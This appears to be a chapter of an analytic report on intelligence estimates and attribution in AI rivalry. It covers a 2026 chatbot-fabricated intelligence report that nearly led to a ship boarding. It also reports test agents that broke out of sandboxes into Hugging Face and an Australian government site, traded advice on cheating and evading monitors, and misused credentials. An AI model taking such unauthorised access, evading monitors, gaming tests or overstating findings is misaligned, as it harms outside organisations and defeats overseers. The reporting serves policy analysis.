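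Many of the indicators had ordinary explanations. A ministry's lights might be on at night because staff had a budget deadline or cleaners were working. Even quite specific indicators produce frequent false alarms when there are enough of them. If an officer watched 20 independent indicators, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary weeks, at least one would appear in 88% of ordinary weeks.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat their reports as confirmation of its fears. The KGB also relied on a computer model that compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 pieces of data. It set American strength at 100, and by 1984 it put Soviet strength at 45, below the 60 that the KGB considered the minimum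 for safety. A single number like that can look objective even though it depends on thousands of debatable choices about what to count.

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Some historians who have used Soviet and East European archives doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. If they are right, the Soviet warning system was less dangerous than its reputation suggests, possibly because the leaders did not trust it.

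### Why analysts repeat these mistakes

Worst-case reasoning treats the most dangerous explanation as the most likely one. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response. A small chance of a terrible event can justify a strong response. But if analysts exaggerate the probability because the event would be terrible, and leaders who read their report then adjust for its severity again, the severity is counted twice. Talk of superintelligence encourages this double counting because the harm people fear includes the loss of the state itself.

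Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. The KGB apparently suggested that its officers in London check whether payments to blood donors had risen, although British donors are unpaid. American officials assumed that if Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, he would prove it to avoid invasion, but he also wanted his enemies, especially Iran, to think he might have them. American AI analysts could make this mistake by assuming that Chinese officials share Silicon Valley's interest in AGI, and Chinese analysts could make it by assuming that an American company acts for its government.

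The role of political pressure in the Iraq failure is still in dispute. The commission found no evidence that pressure from policymakers had changed the agencies' conclusions, though it admitted that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the inquiry had not settled whether the White House had pushed the analysts too hard. Even without an order, an analyst who knows that a minister wants proof of a rival's secret project may check a convenient report less carefully than an inconvenient one.

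AI adds commercial pressure. Companies know more about frontier models than most governments do, so officials ask them how far ahead a rival is. The same companies may want subsidies, looser regulation or tighter export controls on a competitor, and an alarming answer can help them get all three. The companies may still be right, but a government that consulted several with the same interest could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

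The last recurring mistake is to treat missing evidence as proof of concealment. In the first example above, the indicator appears at 80% of sites with a covert project. If it does not appear at B's site, the chance of a covert project should fall from 5% to about 1%. If B hides its work so well that the indicator appears at only 20% of such sites, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. Good concealment therefore makes the indicator's absence less informative, but does not make it evidence of a covert project. An absence is suspicious only if an innocent country would have produced what is missing, as with the fission papers whose absence Flyorov noticed in 1942. Webster's theory about the complex near Beijing does not meet this condition.

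### Where AI differs from weapons programmes

All these mistakes could recur with AI, but some kinds of evidence that eventually exposed them might not be available. In Iraq, investigators searched the country after the invasion and established that there were no stockpiles. In Syria, IAEA inspectors found traces of man-made uranium in the ruins of the building. But if A destroyed B's data centre, A might never learn whether the next model would have been dangerous. A's leaders could go on believing they had prevented a disaster, and its analysts could not learn from a false alarm.

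Nuclear analysts also know roughly how many states have sought nuclear weapons, how long their programmes took and how they tried to hide them. No one has publicly confirmed a covert project to build superintelligence, so any starting estimate, including the 5% used above, is mostly guesswork.

Data centres are also far more common than secret reactors. Suppose B has 1,000 large computing sites and exactly one houses a covert project. If A searches them all with the indicator described above, it should expect about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. A site that sets off the alarm has less than a 1% chance of housing the project. If a second independent indicator appears there, the chance is still only about 6%, and with a third it is about 34%. Searching everywhere thus requires much more specific evidence than checking a site that analysts already have good reason to suspect.

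The time available to correct a mistake may matter most. The West underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for more than 15 years, and the Soviet Union never used those weapons in a war. A state that missed a rival's automated AI research might have only months. This is a fair argument for accepting more false alarms, at least when the response is only to investigate further. It is a much weaker argument for an irreversible response, because acting quickly gives A less time to find out whether two alarms came from the same source.

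### The Chinese ship incident

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship because of the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

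*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst also used AI to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look as reliable as any other report.

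Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials "dug deeper into the report" only just before the planned operation, according to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They discovered that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the interception. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a routine check would have caught the error earlier.

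The evidence for this account is decent but incomplete. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about how China would have responded, and a boarding might have led only to a furious protest. Still, the United States came close to using force against a nuclear-armed rival's ship because of a threat that a chatbot had invented.

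The failure resembles those over Iraq. The chatbot had combined public information with intercepts, so its conclusion may have seemed to rest on two kinds of evidence when it was a single unsupported inference. It also fitted fears at the time, since the United States was at war with a country whose nuclear programme it had long tried to stop. But Curveball's story lasted for years, whereas officials exposed this one before anyone boarded the ship, because they could compare the report with the underlying intelligence. If the chatbot had instead claimed that B's data centre was training a dangerous model, they might have found nothing so definite to check.

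### AI-generated errors in intelligence

American intelligence agencies knew that chatbots make things up. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported their view that generative AI should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". But a formatted report does not show where its claims came from, so readers may not know to be cautious. Human supervision did not prevent the error either. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that a person was directly supervising the chatbot, but that person seems to have had little reason to doubt an answer that looked plausible.

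According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before this incident and that the armed services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for independent investigations, including into whether the military has failed to disclose other serious errors. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) cautions that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

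The senators also want investigators to examine an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. According to Military Times, sources told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show a school there. If so, the software may have processed outdated information faster than anyone could check it, rather than inventing anything. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half.

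Stale information has caused such disasters without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, after the CIA used maps that did not show the embassy's current location. The United States apologised and called it an accident, but many Chinese people and officials never believed this. If American forces had boarded the ship in 2026 and then blamed a chatbot, Beijing might have been just as sceptical.

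Analysts can catch fabricated information by tracing each claim to an original document or intercept that a person has read. To catch outdated information, they need to know when someone last checked the original, because a genuine photograph of B's site may predate its new power station.

AI could also make supposedly separate reports less independent. If three of A's agencies ask the same model about B's building, it may misread the same photograph the same way each time, and A's leaders would see three agencies agree. CNN reported that different parts of the American military use different AI systems, with no single standard for verifying what they produce. Using different systems probably makes identical errors less likely, but without a common standard, an agency may not know that another agency's report came from a chatbot, or which one.

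## Working out who was behind a hostile act

State A's training run has failed, and nobody has yet explained why. A's investigators must establish whether an attack caused the failure, who carried it out and from which machines, and which state, if any, directed or tolerated the attackers. They must also decide how much of their evidence A can make public.

Uncertainty compounds across these questions. Suppose A's investigators think it 80% likely that the run was sabotaged. If it was, they are 80% sure that a particular group of hackers did it, and if that group did it, they are 70% sure that B's government gave the order. The chance that B ordered this group to sabotage the run is then only about 45% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7). A minister who remembered only the 70% figure would think the case against B much stronger than it is.

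### Technical, operational and political evidence

The standard account of attribution is Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's 2015 article "Attributing Cyber Attacks", which covers technical, operational and political evidence. Technical evidence concerns how the intruders got in, and includes malicious code, the computers that controlled it and the records it left. Operational evidence concerns what the intruders looked for, how long they must have prepared, and how much money and skill they needed. Political evidence concerns who would want such an act, and why at that moment.

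Technical evidence is the most precise but often the easiest to fake, because intruders can rent computers in other countries and copy other groups' code. A group might have to imitate someone else's habits for months to fake operational evidence, but several groups may have similar habits. Motive is rarely enough to identify a culprit. B would gain if A's run failed, but so might a competing company, an engineer with a grudge, or a third state that wanted A and B to quarrel. Investigators therefore look for an explanation that fits all three kinds of evidence.

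Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it". They treat it as a matter of degree, which depends on how much time, skill and political will a government devotes to it. A government with good spies may also have evidence from outside the victim's network. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that in 2014 Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of a Russian hacking group and gained access to a security camera near its office, which showed them who came in to work. Such pictures are about as strong as evidence gets, but a government that publishes them will probably lose access to the camera.

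### Stuxnet and Olympic Destroyer

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the machines' speeds while showing the operators normal readings, so the Iranians had reason to suspect bad parts or their own mistakes. By one well-known estimate, Iran had already replaced about 1,000 centrifuges when a Belarusian security company found the software in June 2010.

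Once experts had the code, they could infer its purpose, because it did damage only where it found equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. Writing it had clearly taken a great deal of money and detailed knowledge of the plant, which suggested a state was behind it, and few states had both the means and the motive. Two more years passed before the journalist David Sanger reported, from interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel were responsible. Neither government has formally admitted it. For Iran, the first question was the hardest, which was whether anyone had attacked it at all.

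Olympic Destroyer was easy to recognise as an attack but hard to attribute. In February 2018 this malicious software disrupted the website, wireless network and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. Its code contained misleading clues, and in the following days researchers saw links to North Korea, China and Russia. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that a hidden label in one file matched earlier North Korean software but did not fit the rest of the file. Someone had apparently copied the label to frame North Korea.

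The political evidence also pointed away from North Korea, which had sent athletes to the Games during a thaw with the South. Russia had a grievance, because the organisers had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag after a doping scandal. About two weeks after the attack, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence. American prosecutors charged six of its officers in October 2020, two years and eight months after the ceremony. A government may thus know who attacked long before it can prove it in public. A government that had retaliated based on the first technical clues might have hit the wrong country.

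### How analysts express confidence

American intelligence agencies treat their confidence in a judgement as separate from its probability, as they did with Syria's reactor. By their published standard, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

Agencies can reach the same conclusion with different levels of confidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the American election. The National Security Agency agreed, but with moderate confidence.

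Public statements often combine these judgments in one phrase. If A announced that B was "almost certainly responsible", it might mean that the hackers were almost certainly from B, while the evidence that B's government had sent them was much weaker. It would be safer to give A's leaders a separate probability and confidence level for each question, because a protest might require only that the hackers came from B, while retaliation against B's government would require more.

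### When a state is legally responsible

International law has its own tests for connecting an act to a state. The main text is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The acts of a state organ, such as an army or intelligence service, count as the state's own, even if the organ exceeds its orders. The acts of private people count only in certain cases, mainly when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

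Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In the 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control", under which a state can be responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it funds the group and helps plan its general activities. The International Court of Justice kept to its stricter test in 2007.

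The difference matters for hackers who work for hire. In March 2025 American prosecutors alleged that employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, had hacked some targets at the request of China's security ministries and others on their own initiative, hoping to sell the ministries the results. If B had such a contractor, the strict test would make B responsible for sabotage it ordered but probably not for sabotage the contractor thought up alone. The looser test might cover both, though lawyers dispute whether it fits an informal network of hackers, since the tribunal devised it for armed groups with a military structure.

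A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the court held that this had turned it into an act of the state. States also have a separate duty, which the court set out in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, not to knowingly allow others to use their territory to harm another state. If B knew that criminals on its territory were attacking A's companies and did nothing, B could breach that duty without being responsible for the attack itself.

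The International Court of Justice expects strong evidence. In 2003 it considered whether Iran had laid the mine that nearly sank an American frigate in 1988, and found the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Governments seldom take such disputes to court, and Britain's Attorney General said in 2018 that no law obliges a state to publish its evidence before it responds. But a state that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law itself.

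### When a training run fails

Most training failures have innocent causes. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta traced about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and about 13% to software bugs. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 2,560 interruptions over that period. If these happened independently and at random, the total would commonly vary by about 50 either way, so a saboteur could cause several dozen more without making the total look unusual.

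Developers have since become better at recovering from failures. ByteDance engineers reported in 2025 that a three-month job on 9,600 chips had spent 97% of its time making progress. Recovery systems find a suspect machine, replace it and restart the job, often before anyone has worked out exactly what went wrong. This saves a great deal of money, but it could also remove evidence an investigator would want.

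A's model got worse while the machines kept running, which is harder to notice than an interruption. Sometimes a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's engineers wrote in their 2023 report on Gemini that they expected this to affect training every week or two. While training an earlier model, PaLM, they saw its error rate jump on about 20 occasions. Each time, they went back to a saved copy of the model and skipped some of the data. When they tried the same data with a different saved copy, the jump did not recur, so the data alone was not the cause.

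A saboteur could make an attack look like such a fault by interfering with the hardware, code or training data, either from outside or with an insider's help. Very little interference may be enough. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden fault, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. They tested only a fairly harmless fault, which made the model produce gibberish, and their models were far smaller than frontier ones. Still, a developer might well fail to find 250 bad documents among billions.

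A's investigators would probably start by repeating part of the run from a saved copy on different machines. They would suspect the data or the code if the model got worse again, and the original machines if it did not. They could also compare the code with the record of approved changes and look for signs of an intruder. Two weeks of reruns on 100,000 chips would cost about $67 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. A company in a race might prefer to fix what it could and move on, and the government might then never get an answer.

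Finding B's spies in the company's network would not prove sabotage either. Intelligence agencies spy on AI companies anyway, so the spies might have been there for months without touching the training run. An intrusion at an AI company may also have nothing to do with AI. VOI's *OpenAI Reveals Security Gap, But Ensures User Data is Safe* describes a March 2026 attack on a programming tool that developers in many industries use. Investigators suspected a link to North Korea. The attack affected OpenAI, but the company was one of many possible victims and found no evidence that the attackers had altered its software. To show that B had sabotaged the run, A would need to connect something the intruders did to the fault.

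### Tracing theft and copying

Theft can be easier to trace than sabotage, partly because the stolen material may turn up. Theft also usually leaves records of who opened which files and where they sent them. American prosecutors used such records against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities. The application was evidence that Ding wanted to help China, but it did not show that China had ordered the theft.

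Companies may also keep such cases to themselves. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stole details of its technology, according to a *New York Times* report that CryptoSlate summarised. OpenAI's executives concluded that the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI. They may have been right, but a company is poorly placed to rule out a foreign government's involvement and has commercial reasons to hope there was none.

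If someone steals a model or its data, the copy's behaviour may reveal who took it. In 2024 the Chinese developers of a model called MiniCPM accused three American students of copying it to make their own model, Llama3-V. The Chinese team had trained MiniCPM to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using scans they had never published. The students' model could also read the characters, and made the same mistakes. The students withdrew their model and apologised. A government might deliberately train a model on harmless but secret material, then watch for foreign models whose output reflects it.

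A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, which developers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had connected the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

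A few thousand questions could be ordinary testing, but millions of similar ones from coordinated accounts are hard to explain innocently. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek was responsible for about 150,000 of the exchanges and MiniMax for more than 13 million, so the case against MiniMax looks stronger. In all three cases the evidence concerned companies and did not show that the Chinese government had ordered the copying.

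### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic had made a more serious accusation in November 2025, when it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. The hackers got Claude to help by claiming to work for a legitimate security company that was testing its clients' defences.

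The company was able to describe the operation in detail because the hackers' instructions had passed through its own computers. It also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that did not work. It stated "high confidence" in the link to China but published hardly any of the evidence for it.

Many security researchers objected. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that investigators normally release when they expose a hacking group, such as the addresses of the computers it used, so that others can search their own networks and check the claim. Some critics doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic said, and others pointed out that the company sells AI for cyber defence and has long warned about China. Anthropic also had to correct an early version of its account, which had greatly overstated the speed of Claude's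 requests. Chinese officials denied involvement.

These objections concern different questions. Anthropic was in an excellent position to know that someone had used Claude for hacking, and few people have seriously disputed that. The list of targets is consistent with espionage. But outsiders have to take the link to the Chinese state largely on trust, and "state-sponsored" could mean intelligence officers, a contractor following orders, or a contractor hoping to find a buyer. Anthropic might have privately given a government enough evidence to form a judgement, but the published report would be a poor basis for retaliation.

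A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not have left Anthropic or anyone else such a record, so evidence from AI companies is likely to be most useful against attackers who depend on those companies' models.

### AI agents that left their tests

Everyone in these cases assumed that a person had intended the act, but that assumption began to fail in 2026. In July, many AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

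Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous system had run from beginning to end. The company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it still could not tell which model had driven the agents, and it did not name a culprit.

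The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its unreleased models could find security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some of the test's tasks may have had no solution, and that the agents went looking for answers on other companies' computers. No person had directed the agents to do this. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced the connection on 21 July.

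| Question | What Hugging Face could say on 16 July | What OpenAI's account added |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an attack? | Yes, an unauthorised intrusion | The intrusion was real, but no person had intended it |
| Who carried it out? | AI agents running on an unknown model | OpenAI's research models, during a test |
| Was a state involved? | Unknown | No sign of one |
| What could it show? | Records from its own computers | The agents' instructions, actions and written reasoning |

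OpenAI had been slow to understand what its own agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert about their behaviour on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. If OpenAI's engineers could misjudge their own agents even with full access to the records, a foreign victim would have had little chance of understanding the agents' behaviour from the outside.

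The announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. The review began on 23 July, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. The company checked more than 141,000 test records and found that Claude models had entered or interfered with the systems of three outside organisations. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company had found a fourth case by 10 September.

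Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Anthropic's explanation without disputing it. That is mildly encouraging, though nothing in the report suggested that any victim was Chinese.

### The Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the episode in August while reviewing its past tests and training, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

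Its message went to a mailbox for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the site had a security flaw, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the message arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September.

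A dispute followed over whether it had been an attack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived copies of the site that its own code directed visitors to a page that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's records.

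The tabled documents make the innocent explanation harder to accept. OpenAI said in its message that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a private account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. These actions go beyond reading a badly configured website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or deleted anything, so the harm was small.

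Officials also gave conflicting accounts of how far the agents had gone. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, described contacts with three other public bodies as normal access to public information. One was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to obtain non-public data there before it turned to the Medicare site. Both statements could be true if the agent obtained only public information, but "normal access" would then understate what it had tried to do.

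The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's response procedures were well designed for malicious activity but unsuited to novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The same gap could be more dangerous in a crisis between rivals, because officials whose procedures provide only for deliberate attacks may treat an accident as one.

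### Legal responsibility for an AI agent

Albanese promised legal consequences for OpenAI, but Hall (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that no court had yet heard a case about hacking by an autonomous agent. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a scholar at Georgetown University, told Hall that the companies alone should bear responsibility.

Under the usual tests, the United States was not responsible for the Australian breach. OpenAI is a private company, and nobody has suggested that the American government gave the agent its task or controlled what it did. A state's duty to prevent harm from its territory depends on what it knows, and the government could hardly have stopped an intrusion that OpenAI itself did not discover until August. The United States might be responsible if such breaches became common and the government did nothing about them.

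Legal responsibility would be different if a government ran the test, because the acts of a state organ count as the state's own even when they exceed its orders. OpenAI has also described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which an OpenAI model took two actions that the institute had not authorised. The institute had not told the agents clearly how they could use the internet. If the model had broken into a foreign government's network, Britain might have been legally responsible. In one of the two actions, the model used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public, so an investigator who traced only the credential could have blamed the wrong company.

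State ownership would not automatically make a state legally responsible for a hostile act by a company such as DeepSeek. The legal test is whether the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions, and partial ownership proves neither. A frightened government might apply that test less carefully.

### Telling an accident from an act of state

The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) noted that the news from Australia broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Cory Alpert, a contributor to the newspaper, thought it raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry and Chinese investigators had found the intrusion first, they would have needed to work out that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

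Investigators could have started with what the agents were looking for. One was looking for statistics on health spending, which are of little use to a spy, and the agents at Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI's models even copied some private test data into a public collection. But the agents at Hugging Face also gathered passwords and gained wide control of the company's computers, as a state preparing for sabotage would. An investigator who saw only that stage would have had good reason for alarm.

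Carelessness is another clue, though a weak one. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where they exchanged advice on cheating and on hiding from their monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". A professional spy would be unlikely to put an employer's name in a username, but anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could easily have used such names. Olympic Destroyer showed why investigators should not rely on labels that an intruder could have chosen.

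The sophistication of an attack has become a less reliable clue to who was behind it. Analysts of Stuxnet could reason that only a state would have the money and expertise to build it. But the AI agents at Hugging Face found and combined previously unknown flaws over a few days, without any person directing them. Sophistication will become even less reliable as a clue as more groups gain access to such models.

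The most persuasive clue may be that the same behaviour appeared in unrelated places. Martin describes how Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, used public records to link agents with the same characteristics to attempts on an Australian health institute, a university library in New Mexico and an American data site. The agents seem to have been looking for ordinary information, and a government spying on Australia would have little reason to probe a library in New Mexico. Transluce's evidence did not come from OpenAI, which said that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

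The best evidence would be the company's own records, which include the task it set and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its account of the Hugging Face incident, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour. An American or Australian reader could see this as reasonably strong support for OpenAI's account. But all three organisations are American, and a Chinese official might wonder whether OpenAI had removed evidence before they saw it. The official would also know that American intelligence agencies now work closely with AI companies on codebreaking.

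Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that Australia and OpenAI should be able to resolve the matter because Australia wants the company there. In the same position, China would not have that reason to be patient. It might also have had to judge the case without OpenAI's help for 12 weeks, the time the company took to tell Australia. Now that agents are widely known to have escaped from tests, a state could also pass off a deliberate intrusion as another accident. Nothing suggests that any state has done this, but the excuse is more plausible than it was before July 2026.

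Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and thinks observers were too quick to see bad intentions in the software. The comparison is useful for attribution because it separates the decision to launch from the choice of target. OpenAI's staff decided to run a test, and the agents chose Hugging Face as the target.

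## Whether deterrence depends on attribution

A's investigators may identify only a probable culprit, or none. Critics of MAIM think this undermines the whole idea, while its defenders think it hardly matters.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including that a state under attack knows who launched the missiles. They doubt that this would hold for AI. An AI system could imitate another country's coding style and communication habits, or the attacker might be a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. They think attribution could then be "genuinely impossible, not just difficult". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, and that the prospect of disruption can deter a rival even if no one can trace the saboteur.

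Calling attribution "genuinely impossible" is probably too strong. Nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, yet the public learned within days that they were OpenAI's. But that was because OpenAI came forward, which a hostile state would be unlikely to do.

### Deterring a race and deterring sabotage

The two sides are mostly talking about deterring different acts. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter states from racing for dominance. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about deterring an attack, which under MAIM is the sabotage.

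Hendrycks and Khoja are largely right about racing. Suppose B's project would cost 30 and be worth 100 if it succeeded. If there is a 60% chance that someone will sabotage it, B would gain 10 on average (0.4 × 100 − 30). If the chance is 80%, B would lose 10 on average. B can calculate this without knowing who the saboteur would be.

B does need to know that restraint would make it safer. If saboteurs wreck 70% of bids for dominance and 60% of ordinary commercial projects, B gains little protection by choosing an ordinary project. Anonymous sabotage makes this problem worse, because criminals, competitors and other states can attack harmless projects without anyone knowing which attacks were related to racing.

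B must also realise that sabotage is happening or likely. Iran spent a long time blaming faulty parts for the damage from Stuxnet, and a state that blames bugs will try to fix them and carry on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Stuxnet as a precedent for a world of mutual sabotage, along with Allied attacks on Germany's wartime nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. These are better precedents for delaying a programme than for deterring one, because sabotage alone did not persuade the target to give up in any of them.

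Deterring sabotage by threatening punishment does depend on attribution, because A cannot punish a saboteur it cannot identify. If B expects to remain anonymous, it might sabotage A's projects for commercial gain as readily as for safety. A could rely on denial instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, which would protect it from any attacker, whether or not A can identify it.

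Two of Wildeford and Delaney's objections to MAIM are in tension. They argue that the victim's threats could deter sabotage, and point out that America's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But China would fear such a response only if it expected the United States to trace the attack. Difficult attribution therefore partly helps MAIM, because a state's threat of sabotage is more believable when it has less retaliation to fear.

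Physical attacks are much harder to carry out anonymously. William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, remarked in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security and surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving MAIM dangerously unstable because it would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. The victim of a strike would know whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore works better for covert sabotage than for physical attacks, which are the most likely to start a war.

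### Whether an unsigned act can convey a demand

Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to serve as a warning. A can comply only if it knows that someone sent the warning and what the sender wants.

Suppose A's engineers prove that someone corrupted their training run but cannot identify the saboteur. The saboteur might want A to stop automating its research, abandon the model, or accept inspectors. It might also be a competitor that only wants A to lose. Because A does not know who the saboteur is, it cannot ask what the saboteur wants or offer reassurance. If A stops automating its research and the sabotage continues, A cannot tell whether it misunderstood the demand or has a second saboteur.

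Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it and knows that the other does, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a wider attack. If B had warned A not to automate its research, and A's run failed just after A started doing so, A could guess who was responsible and what they wanted. But A would then be attributing the act to B, based on motive and timing. MAIM therefore needs at least rough attribution to convey demands, though not to make projects fail.

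A saboteur could also admit responsibility privately to the target state while denying it in public. The two governments could then negotiate without a public outcry for revenge. Since another state might falsely claim responsibility, the saboteur would have to mention a detail that only the culprit could know.

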